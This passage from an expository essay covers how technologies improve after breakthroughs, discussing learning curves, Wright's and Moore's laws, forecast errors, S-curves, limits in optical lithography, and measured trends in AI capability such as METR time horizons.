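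Electricity generation shows how much an industry can gain from advances made elsewhere. In 1910 power stations burned seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour, and by the 1960s they needed less than nine-tenths of a pound. Kline and Rosenberg attribute this nearly eightfold gain to a long series of minor improvements, with no sudden major change in the process. Metallurgists developed new alloy steels, which allowed power stations to run at higher temperatures and pressures, while engineers improved the boilers and turbines.

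Experience improves a technology in two ways. People get better at running the equipment they have, and they notice faults and opportunities that designers can act on in the next version. Rosenberg calls the second "learning by using". Fitting the new designs into an old plant usually costs more than including them in a new one, so a company may have to invest again to benefit. Landau and Rosenberg note that specialist engineering firms designed the same kind of chemical plant for many clients, so they could learn from more plants than any one manufacturer owned. By the 1960s, specialist contractors were building nearly three-quarters of major new plants.

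Aircraft makers learned from their customers in a similar way. Britain had a commercial jet, the Comet, about two years before the United States, but American jets with much better performance soon overtook it. Boeing's 707 did better than Douglas's DC-8. Kline and Rosenberg think this was partly because Boeing reached the market earlier, and perhaps more because it quickly corrected its initial mistakes about the size and range that airlines wanted.

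Hollander's *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* examined DuPont's production of rayon, an artificial fibre, using detailed cost records from several plants over thirty years. Hollander attributed most of the productivity gains to technical change, which suggests that practice with unchanged equipment played a smaller part. A learning curve alone doesn't show whether workers became more skilled or engineers changed the plant, because it only relates cost to accumulated production.

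### An estimate for the whole economy

Refining and rayon could be unusual. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2016) tried to estimate where productivity growth came from across nearly all private American businesses outside farming between 1983 and 2013. It considered three sources: firms improving their own products, taking over a competitor's market with a better version of its product, or creating a new kind of product.

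Garcia-Macia and colleagues had no direct record of products improving, so they inferred it from employment. In their model, a firm that improves its own product grows a little, while a firm that takes over a competitor's product grows a lot at once and the competitor shrinks or closes. Actual firms had far more small changes in employment than a model with only takeovers would produce. They concluded that firms improving their own products accounted for 59% of productivity growth in the first decade, 64% in the second and 73% in the third. The share from new kinds of product fell from 13% to 5%.

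These figures agree with the refining evidence less closely than they appear to, because the categories depend on who owns a product, not on how new the method is. An aircraft maker that replaces its propeller planes with jets might count as improving its own product, even though the jet engine was a breakthrough. The model also assumes that firms' improvements to their own products are, on average, the same size as those competitors make when they take over a product. If competitors make larger improvements, the share attributed to firms' own improvements is too high.

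Jo and Kim (2026), who also use American firm data, find that firms contribute more to growth by taking over other firms' products than by improving their own. That could be true of a typical innovation even if firms improve their own products so often that these improvements contribute more in total. Either way, the economy-wide estimate is much weaker evidence about what follows a breakthrough than a record of one process over time.

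### Would the gains exist without the invention?

Nobody could have improved fluid cracking before someone thought of the fluidised bed. Landau and Rosenberg make the general point that small improvements to a design become possible only once a major innovation has provided something to improve. It therefore seems wrong to credit the invention only with the gain it brought when first introduced.

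This objection is correct about causation. The gains from an invention and its improvements multiply, so removing either one can eliminate most of the total. If each were credited with all the gains that would be lost without it, the two shares would add up to more than 100%. The 80% share for fuel therefore shows when the saving arrived, and it doesn't mean that refiners could have had 80% of the saving without the new processes.

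But the invention doesn't account for all the later gains either, because refiners would have kept improving the old method. Labour in the Tube and Tank process fell by about 6% a year from 1922 to 1938. At that rate it would have fallen from 4.4 hours in 1938 to 1.5 in 1955, while Fluid cracking actually reached 0.4. On a logarithmic scale, about 45% of the saving over those 17 years might have happened without catalytic cracking. This calculation is crude, since thermal cracking might have reached a limit and catalytic cracking also made better petrol.

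The objection is also strong when "the invention" means the general principle of catalytic cracking, but weaker when it means any particular first version. Three inventors independently had the idea of continuous cracking in 1909, and a fourth followed in 1915. By 1922 companies were operating four such processes, so losing any one of them would probably have made little difference. Standard Oil's group needed only six years to produce an alternative to Houdry's process.

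The speed of progress depends on when improvements arrive. A buyer in 1942 could get only the performance of the first Fluid plant, no matter how much later progress built on it.

### What each source of improvement needs

Larger units require construction, money and enough customers. Landau and Rosenberg report that the most efficient size for a chemical plant often exceeded demand in even the largest western European countries, so firms there needed substantial exports to justify building one. Advances borrowed from other industries depend on how quickly those industries progress. A power company could have a better turbine design and still have to wait for steel that could withstand the heat. Operators need a working plant to gain skill, and learning by using also requires a later version to which the lessons can be applied.

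Research alone can produce new designs, new catalysts in the laboratory and better calculations. Much of the alpha phase is this kind of work, although the phase also needs experiments and pilot plants. Improvement after the alpha phase may need little new science. When Kline and Rosenberg wrote, nobody had an acceptable analysis of how a bicycle with a rider stays stable, but a century of small changes had made bicycles cheap and reliable. They argue that engineers mostly use what they already know and turn to research only when that fails.

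The better people can predict what a design will do, the more research could replace production. Kline and Rosenberg observe that engineers with perfect knowledge would get the design right the first time. Because engineers don't have that knowledge, they have to build something, find out what is wrong and try again. They can go through many rounds before anyone builds another plant if they can test changes by calculation or in small experiments. But when a fault appears only after months of full-scale operation, each round takes at least that long, however many researchers work on it.

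## How learning curves are modelled

The best-known learning curve comes from aircraft manufacturing. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, proposed a rule for the cost of building one model of aeroplane in one plant. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe it, the cost falls as a power of the number of planes the plant has built so far:

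cost = a · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Researchers call this Wright's law and now apply it to whole industries as well as single plants.

The formula means that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Suppose each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8. Getting from the first unit to unit x takes log₂ x doublings, so unit x costs a · 0.8^(log₂ x), which equals a · x^(log₂ 0.8). Since log₂ 0.8 is about −0.32, b is about 0.32. For any b, doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% is typical of published estimates, according to *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009).

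At that rate, ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8^10, or about 11% of what the first unit cost. The first five doublings, from unit 1 to unit 32, reduce it to about 33%, which is half of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale. A factory that makes one unit a week would reach unit 32 in about seven months, but would need another 19 years to complete the next five doublings and reach unit 1,024.

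At constant output, the yearly rate of improvement is b divided by the number of years since production began. With b at 0.32, costs are falling by about 3% a year after ten years and 1% a year after thirty-two. A new technology therefore improves fastest at first, even if nobody's effort changes, because the early doublings of cumulative output take little time. This may explain some of the fast progress that Korzekwa found after breakthroughs, since the new method was at the start of its learning curve and the old one was far along.

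The size of the burst depends on where the count starts. If engineers bring experience equivalent to 1,000 units from an older product, the next 1,000 units are only one doubling and cut the cost by 20%. If they start from the first unit, about the same number would cut it by 89%. Wright's law doesn't determine how much old experience carries over to a new method.

### When production grows exponentially

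Few successful products have constant output. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = x₀ · e^(kt), where k is its yearly growth rate. Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = a · x₀^(−b) · e^(−bkt)

If cumulative production grows exponentially, cost falls by the same percentage every year, as Sahal pointed out in 1979, and there is no burst of progress. With a 20% learning rate, costs fall by 20% a year if cumulative production doubles yearly, and by about 7% a year if it grows 25% yearly. The rate of progress after a breakthrough, g, is b times k, where b measures how much people learn from each doubling and k is the growth rate of cumulative production, so g depends equally on both.

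Researchers use "Moore's law" as a general name for costs that fall by a fixed percentage each year. The name comes from Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every two years. Sahal's result means that Wright's law and Moore's law describe the same cost history whenever production has grown exponentially.

The table shows how the learning rate and the growth of production combine. It converts estimates from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) into learning rates and yearly percentages.

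| Technology | Time for cumulative production to double | Learning rate | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1.2 years | 44% | 39% |
| Solar modules | 2.2 years | 23% | 11% |
| Wind turbines | 1.9 years | 5% | 4% |
| Primary aluminium | 7.5 years | 13% | 2% |
| Milk | 99 years | 83% | 2% |

A learning rate alone is a poor guide to how fast a technology improves. Milk has by far the highest learning rate in the table, at 83%, yet it improved about as slowly as aluminium because its cumulative production takes a century to double. (Milk's figures measure performance instead of cost.) The 83% also depends on a guess about earlier production. Records rarely go back to a product's first unit, so Lafond and colleagues assumed that production had always grown at the observed rate. For a product that grows 1% a year, this adds a hundred years of output to the starting count,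 which makes each later doubling very slow and the estimated gain per doubling very large.

### How well the two laws forecast

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these laws and several rivals on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each law only to data from before a chosen past date, then comparing its forecasts with what happened next. One rival, from Goddard, relates cost to current yearly production and so represents the savings from large-scale manufacturing. Another, which combines Wright's law with a time trend, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

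Across 37,745 forecast errors, Wright's law did best and Moore's law was close behind. Goddard's law was worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as scale. But the gap was small, and yearly production rarely fell in these records, so they are a weak test of whether experience or scale matters more. Differences between technologies were about ten times larger than differences between laws, so a forecaster would gain more from knowing which technology the forecast concerns than from choosing the right formula.

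Nagy and colleagues measured forecast error as the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of this gap started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. In base-10 logarithms, this means a typical forecast is off by a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty.

A simple model explains why the errors grow. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

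log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and the shock is a random amount that differs from year to year. Shocks are permanent in a random walk, so future progress starts from the current cost, whereas in a model with a straight trend line, costs soon return to the line after a bad year.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and extend that average τ years ahead. If σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, then

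expected squared error = σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which is repeated every year. With five past changes, the squared error is 1.2σ² for next year, 10σ² five years ahead and 100σ² twenty years ahead. Beyond five years, most of the squared error comes from the drift estimate.

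This matters just after a breakthrough, when the record of the new method is very short. With two yearly changes on record, the squared error of a ten-year forecast is 60σ², and five-sixths of that comes from uncertainty about the drift. With twenty changes, it is 15σ². The formula also assumes that the drift stays the same, which is in doubt when a method is new.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based on five past changes. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They could match the size by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year, but they chose that percentage to fit the errors. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gives only about 25%. They say they can't tell whether the model is specified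 correctly, because most of the records are so short.

They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. In their fitted line, the typical shock is about 0.10 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.1 a year and 0.40 for one whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year. They had no prior reason to expect this. If the pattern applies more widely, very fast progress is harder to forecast, even when it follows a trend.

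The results cover only technologies that were already improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and excluded 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The price of solar modules, by contrast, fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. So the tests show that an existing trend tends to continue, but not how often new technologies develop one.

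Forecasts can overestimate or underestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress was slower than the model predicted at the longest horizons. But the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which both experts and statistical models tended to underestimate cost reductions.

Lafond and colleagues then gave Wright's law an advantage by using the actual future production of 51 technologies in its forecasts. It still forecast costs only slightly better than Moore's law, and when one law was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction. The two laws perform similarly because adding up production smooths out its swings. If yearly production grows by 10% on average with random swings, the swings in the growth of cumulative production are only about a fifth as large, so experience grows almost steadily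 over time. To tell the two laws apart, researchers need products whose production rose and fell sharply.

### Does production cause the improvement?

The laws give similar forecasts when past trends continue, but their forecasts differ if the pace of production changes. If Wright's law is causal, a government could make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it. If costs fall over time regardless of production, buying more now would only get the government more units at today's price.

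There is also a possible reversal of cause and effect, because lower prices lead people to buy more. The economist William Nordhaus built a simple model of this problem, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer explain. Suppose costs fall by s a year for reasons unrelated to production, demand would grow by w a year at constant prices, and each 1% fall in price raises demand by ε%. If b is the true effect of experience, someone who fits Wright's law to the data will instead find an exponent of

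(s + b·w) / (w + s·ε)

For example, suppose b is zero, so experience has no effect on costs. If s and w are both 5% and ε is 1, costs fall 5% a year while production grows 10% a year. The formula then gives an exponent of 0.5, which means a learning rate of 29%. The curve would fit perfectly even though experience caused none of the fall in costs. Adding a time trend to the regression should in principle solve this problem, but experience usually grows so smoothly that the regression can't separate its effect from that of time.

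Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer looked for an exception in American military production during the Second World War. Demand depended mainly on the fighting and much less on price, and it rose very quickly, then levelled off and fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 cars a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling more or less continuously.

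They assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in costs came from a product's own accumulated production and how much from a time trend common to all products.

| Data | Learning rate with a time trend included | Share of the cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Total unit cost, more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
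| Contract prices, by military service | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that, overall, experience and the time trend contributed about equally. When they used experience alone to explain labour per unit, they got the classic learning rate of 20%. Including a time trend and using monthly changes reduced it to 14%. So production seems to have caused improvement, but an ordinary learning curve exaggerated the effect.

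The evidence is stronger for labour than for contract prices. If each military service has its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappears, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out the original value. The results also depend on estimates of how much the factories had produced before the records began, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer thought no plausible estimate would raise the time trend's share above about 70%. Factories mostly built large numbers of fixed designs, so the war is a better guide to manufacturing than to technologies that engineers keep redesigning.

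"Experience" in this study can include much more than practice. Research spending rose quickly during the war, and the researchers had no monthly figures for it by product. New machinery may also matter. Using better data on the equipment used to build Liberty ships, a famous example of wartime learning, Thompson found that it explained most of the gain in labour productivity. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped rising when production slowed, which is hard to explain by cumulative production. However, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer didn't see this pattern across their larger sample.

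Production can also lower costs indirectly, by making research worthwhile. Sinclair and colleagues studied a large chemical company and found that costs followed production most closely for products with their own research projects on the manufacturing process. They argued that a company that expects to make a lot of something has more reason to look for a cheaper way to make it. If so, production matters because it pays for research, and another source of money might work as well.

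Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before commercial production began. They attribute the gains to deliberate research and development, which included creating new materials, changing processes and making features smaller. *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that scientific advances help engineers find better designs at this stage. These cases show that fast improvement doesn't require commercial production, but they don't show that experience is unnecessary, since laboratories were still making things, testing them and trying again. Funk and Magee also chose technologies that had improved, so their sample can't show how often research alone is enough.

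### Why some designs improve more slowly

If trial and error matters most, a model of it should be able to explain the shape of a learning curve. McNerney and colleagues built one in which a technology consists of several components, each with its own cost. Changing a component affects others that depend on it. A new engine, for example, might require a different gearbox and frame. At each step, the model picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and everything it affects. It keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.

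If a design has a single component whose cost can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that a random attempt beats the current cost c is c. A successful attempt halves the cost on average, so the average fall per attempt is c × c/2. Progress slows as the design improves because fewer attempts succeed, from half of them at a cost of 0.5 to one in a hundred at 0.01. The cost eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. This is Wright's law with b equal to 1, derived without assuming a fixed gain per doubling.

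Now suppose each change affects d components, counting the one that the model picked. All d new costs must add up to less than before, and good draws for all of them at once are rare. In the simplest case, halving the cost makes success about 2^d times less likely. The exponent becomes

b = 1 / (γ·d)

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1, a tenfold reduction in cost takes about ten times as many attempts when d is 1, and a thousand times as many when d is 3. A γ·d of 3 gives a learning rate of about 20%, the typical published value. That agreement is encouraging but weak, because nobody has a good independent way to measure γ.

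The long-run exponent varies with how much a design's components depend on one another, not with how many there are. A design with more components does, however, spend more attempts in an initial phase before the power law appears. In a real design some components have many connections and others few, and the one that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost. If there is only one such bottleneck, the total cost stays flat for long stretches and then drops sharply when someone improves it. With several equally bad bottlenecks, the steps average out and progress looks smooth. A technology's cost can therefore drop suddenly during its improvement period without any new principle.

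The model's random attempts are a crude representation of engineering. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled designer should do better by using knowledge of science and earlier designs, and that engineers often redesign a technology to change which parts depend on which. Making parts more independent would raise b in the model. They suggested testing this by comparing engineers' charts of real designs with the learning curves of the same technologies, but didn't do so.

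### What would count as experience in AI

The model's horizontal axis is the number of attempts at improvement, which hardly any industry records. Researchers use cumulative production as a stand-in, or else investment, installed capacity, research spending or time. McNerney and colleagues note that researchers disagree about which is best. Production in the ordinary sense is a poor choice for AI, because a company can copy a trained model at almost no cost and learns nothing about how to train a better one by doing so.

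The number of models trained is closer to Wright's count of aeroplanes, but it would give a small test model the same weight as one that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Counting only the largest models would solve this, but would leave out most of the work researchers do to find out what to put into them.

Experiments are the closest match to the attempts in McNerney and colleagues' model, but they are hard to count from outside a company and vary in value. Researchers may learn less from ten variations on one idea than from one test of a better idea, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

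Computation is easier to estimate, and it gives large experiments more weight. But neural scaling results show that training a model with more computation tends to make it better even if researchers learn nothing, whereas Wright's law describes how earlier work improves the next product. A plot of effective compute against total computation used would mix these two effects, because both quantities include training computation. A cleaner learning curve would show how the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls as the total computation used for experiments grows.

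Customer use can reveal faults, as in Rosenberg's "learning by using", and supply examples for further training. But a billion routine requests may contain very little new information.

Past data may not be enough to choose between measures of experience. Suppose the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every year, while accumulated experiments double and accumulated use quadruples. A curve based on experiments with b equal to 1 and a curve based on use with b equal to 0.5 both fit perfectly. Then suppose AI systems start running experiments, so that the accumulated total grows sixteenfold in a year while use still quadruples. The first curve predicts that the computation needed will fall by a factor of sixteen, and the second predicts that it will halve. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any two measures that have both grown exponentially.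 To separate them, researchers would need a period when one sped up sharply relative to the other, as military production did relative to time during the war.

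## When fast improvement ends

Wright's law has no ceiling, but many methods do stop improving. People usually describe this with an S-curve, a path that starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens near a limit. The most common version is the logistic curve, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, define by its rate of growth:

growth in y per year = k · y · (1 − y/L)

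Here y is performance, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when y is tiny compared with L. The term in brackets is close to 1 at first, so performance grows almost exponentially. The term falls to 0.5 when performance reaches half the ceiling. This is the inflection point, where the absolute gain per year is largest. Percentage growth, though, is fastest at the start. On a logarithmic chart, the S-curve starts as a nearly straight line and gradually flattens.

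### Why a method slows

Engineers tend to fix the easy flaws first, and later attempts succeed less often, as in McNerney and colleagues' model of trial and error. This slows progress but never stops it, so any hard limit on improvement must have another cause.

Fast improvement may end for a physical reason. Henderson's (1994) *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* recounts Foster's argument that the wind can drive a sailing ship only so fast, however much shipbuilders refine the design. Sahal thought a design could also become too large, too small or too complex to extend further.

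Companies may also move their money and researchers to a rival method before the old one reaches any limit. A plot of the old method's performance over time then levels off as if it had hit a ceiling, while a plot against cumulative research effort ends partway up the curve. Work on the old method can also resume. Henderson cites the makers of gas lighting, who improved it so much when electric light appeared that they nearly bankrupted Edison's new company.

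### Why the ceiling is hard to see early

Suppose the performance of two methods starts at 1 and initially doubles every year, but one method has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000.

| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 |

When each method reaches 10, the first grows at 0.90k and the second at 0.99k, or about 87% and 99% a year. The second still has ten times as much room to grow, but it reached 10 only about six weeks sooner.

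Ordinary noise would hide this difference. The two growth rates differ by about 0.06 a year in natural logarithms, while Farmer and Lafond's results suggest yearly shocks of 0.4 or more for costs that change this fast. With that much noise, a forecaster would need about forty years of growth at these rates to bring the error in the average down to the size of the difference, and the first method would have flattened decades earlier.

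Even perfect data on early growth may not be enough to predict when it will slow. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, then slow down. Before any of them slows, curves with different ceilings are identical. In their more realistic example, a technology's early adopters behave differently from everyone else, so early sales contain no information about how many of the other customers will eventually buy.

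A logistic curve fitted before the inflection point tends to predict a slowdown too early. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the actual inflection. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend to be about twice the current level. Forecasts of world oil production show a similar pattern. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted a global peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters repeatedly predicted that the peak was near while production continued to rise.

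An attempt to find the ceiling of AI progress had the same problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, although the two fits weren't strictly comparable.

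A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so the fit implied that horizons would at most double from their mid-2025 level, which METR put at under four hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos to its chart with a horizon of 16 hours or more, but warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses that chart, which ends with Mythos. Ge and colleagues had presented a plateau only as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, and had said that data alone couldn't rule out either. Mythos's result doesn't settle the question, because a logistic curve with a higher ceiling could still fit.

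### How successive S-curves make a smooth trend

A field can keep improving even though each method eventually levels off, as long as new methods keep arriving. If each method raises performance tenfold before it levels off, and a new one takes over every five years, the field improves a hundredfold per decade, or 58% a year. Progress looks smooth if each new method overtakes the old one at about the time the old one slows down, but it pauses if the new method arrives late.

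The curves can also multiply instead of replacing one another, as when several components of a system improve together. Ge and colleagues analysed a product of logistic curves with the same initial growth rate and evenly spaced inflection points. Their result implies that the product's growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of curves that have not yet flattened. Performance keeps rising until the last curve flattens, but by a shrinking percentage. Steady exponential growth therefore requires a continuing supply of new curves.

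The usual measure of progress in optical fibre is the data rate multiplied by the distance the signal travels. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the long trend in this measure as a series of S-curves, one for each generation of the technology. Most changes of generation required one significant advance, but the change from the third to the fourth required three at once, so the fourth generation arrived late. Faster growth afterwards brought performance back to the earlier trend.

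If an improvement requires several advances at once, that can explain both why it is delayed and why it is fast when it comes. Progress can build up for years without affecting the record, as it did with transatlantic aircraft, and engineers can use all of it together once the last advance is ready.

Laser Focus World, a trade magazine, describes some fibre-optic advances of the 1990s that depended on one another. A new optical amplifier boosted a wide band of wavelengths, which made sending many channels through one fibre attractive, but engineers first had to make the amplifier boost all the channels about equally. By December 1994 a Bell Labs researcher had sent 16 channels of 2.5 gigabits per second through 1,420 km of fibre. By April 1999 a Japanese team had sent 50 channels of 10 gigabits per second through 4,000 km. If these two demonstrations are comparable, data rate times distance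 grew about 35-fold in a little over four years, doubling roughly every ten months.

Despite the pause and the burst, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in fibre's record between 1975 and 2000. The optics society Optica reports that the capacity of a single fibre grew about a hundredfold per decade over thirty years. Extending this trend would have produced good long-run forecasts but missed the pause. A forecaster who studied only the third generation could have concluded that fibre had little room left to improve.

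Particle accelerator performance followed three S-curves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. In *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020), AI Impacts attributes each slowdown to diminishing returns from existing designs and each recovery to new ones. As with fibre, new designs restored the rate of progress without putting the record far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts reports this for both particle energy and the energy available when two particles collide.

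A long plateau is weak evidence of a permanent ceiling. For example, AI Impacts reports that the land speed record stopped rising for 12 years after 1909 and for 24 years after 1939, then started rising again both times.

### When performance moves in steps

Many technologies don't follow an S-curve closely enough for it to be useful in forecasting. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues collected data on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and computer memory. They held back the last five years of each record and tested how well various models predicted them.

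The Step And Wait model treats performance as flat except for sudden steps, and estimates the size of the steps and the waits between them. For incandescent lamps, it estimates an average step of about 12% and an average wait of nearly 20 years. For magnetic storage, it estimates steps of about 42% every 15 months.

| Forecast | Median error over five years |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.45 |
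| Logistic curve | 0.27 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, and none of these forecasts used extra information such as the number of competing technologies. With that information, Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13, while the logistic curve's rose to 0.31.

The logistic curve did slightly worse than assuming no progress, but this result depends partly on how the test was set up. Sood and colleagues measured the best product on sale, which stays the same until somebody launches a better one, even if laboratories are steadily improving the technology. The test period was also short, and several technologies apparently didn't change during it, which favours a flat forecast. The comparison is therefore good evidence against using logistic curves to predict the next five years, but weaker evidence about the shape of progress over fifty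 years.

A method that improves in irregular steps can look exhausted when it isn't. Sood and Tellis describe gas-discharge lamps, which stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put them ahead again.

### The limits of optical lithography

In principle, a forecaster could avoid fitting a curve and calculate the ceiling from physics. Experts tried this with optical lithography, which chipmakers use to print circuits. The machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The smallest feature it can print is

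smallest feature = k₁ · wavelength / NA

The numerical aperture, NA, measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the coating and the rest of the manufacturing process. In the late 1970s, experts thought the shortest practical wavelength was about 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), k₁ was about 1 and NA could not usefully exceed 0.167. These values gave a limit of about 1.44 microns, and they expected X-rays or electron beams to replace light before the end of the 1980s.

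The 0.167 came from a focusing problem. A bigger lens prints finer features but keeps the image sharp over a shallower depth, equal to 0.5 · wavelength / NA². Chipmakers wanted this depth to be three times the smallest feature, as a margin of error. With k₁ at 1, that requires an NA of 0.5 / 3, or 0.167. The supposed physical limit therefore depended on the factor of three, which was a manufacturing requirement.

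Henderson describes several advances that lowered the limit. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the smallest feature, which raised the useful NA to 0.5 and lowered the limit to 0.48 microns. Lens makers, led by Nikon and Canon, built lenses that experts had thought impossible. Better coatings and process control reduced k₁ to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in research settings. Halving k₁ lowers the limit to 0.24 microns, one-sixth of the original forecast, using the same equation and wavelength.

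When Henderson wrote in 1994, experts had settled on a new limit of around 0.2 microns, which optical lithography also passed. *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography*, in Optics & Photonics News, reports that an expert said in 2002 that the 45-nanometre generation of chips would require a new technology unless somebody made a major invention, but that the industry later passed that threshold "without fanfare". Goossens, a physicist, puts k₁ below 0.30 today for the most demanding layers still printed with deep ultraviolet light. EEJournal reported in 2014 that the long-promised successor, extreme ultraviolet light, still wasn't ready.

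Mistaken beliefs about limits also affected where companies invested. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography by 1994. According to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, the X-ray effort rested mostly on the false assumption that optical methods would stop at 0.25 microns. Henderson points out that if X-rays or electron beams had taken over on schedule, historians could have explained optical lithography as a method that ran out of usable wavelengths. Some of the neat S-curves in the historical record may therefore flatten because people stopped trying to improve the technology, not because it had reached its limit.

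This is only one case, and Henderson chose it because the technology had lasted unexpectedly long. She also cites aerospace engineers who predicted the limits of the piston engine from basic physics. The equation for lithography was sound too, but the errors came from treating the lenses, coatings and factory practice of the time as fixed. A predicted physical limit is more credible when it doesn't depend on such assumptions.

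### Forecasting the rate and the duration

On a logarithmic scale, the gain during the improvement period is g·T, the rate of progress multiplied by how long it lasts. A given percentage error in either has the same effect on the estimated gain, but early data contain much more information about the rate than about the duration.

Suppose a new method is doubling in performance every year. An error of up to 10% in the rate would change a ten-year forecast of 1,024-fold improvement to between 512-fold and 2,048-fold. But if the doubling could last from three to fifteen years, the total gain could be anywhere from 8-fold to about 33,000-fold. Another year of precise measurements would reduce the uncertainty from the rate much more than the uncertainty from how long the doubling lasts.

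Better estimates of T require evidence from outside the performance record. Sandberg and colleagues recommend using whatever is known about the process behind the curve, including any independent evidence about the ceiling. For example, the size of the population limits how many people a disease can infect. The 100% maximum on an AI test is only a limit of the test, since a better AI could still score higher on a harder one. Without an independent ceiling, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth starts slowing sharply at a low level.

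Past cases give only a wide range for T. Fast progress lasted about two years for copper-oxide superconductors and jet cars, and 16 years for lasers. Fibre capacity grew fast for thirty years, but only through several generations of technology. The duration of fast progress in a whole field also depends on whether the next method arrives in time, so a forecast for a single method should allow for a much shorter period than a forecast for the field.

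## How AI performance rose after its own advances

For some AI breakthroughs, researchers have measured both the jump in performance and the improvement that followed. The early jumps were mostly modest. Grace found progress in computer chess so smooth that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning. It was only a few years ahead of earlier entries, although the contest was too new to have much of a trend.

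The gains after AlexNet were larger. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

Go is the clearest early case of a large jump in AI performance, and rapid progress continued after it. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. The next year a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 100 games to none. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and shogi as well as Go.

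### The transformer's growing advantage

Until 2017, many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time. That year Google researchers introduced the transformer, which processes a whole passage in parallel and can relate each word to the others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much of the later progress came from this change.

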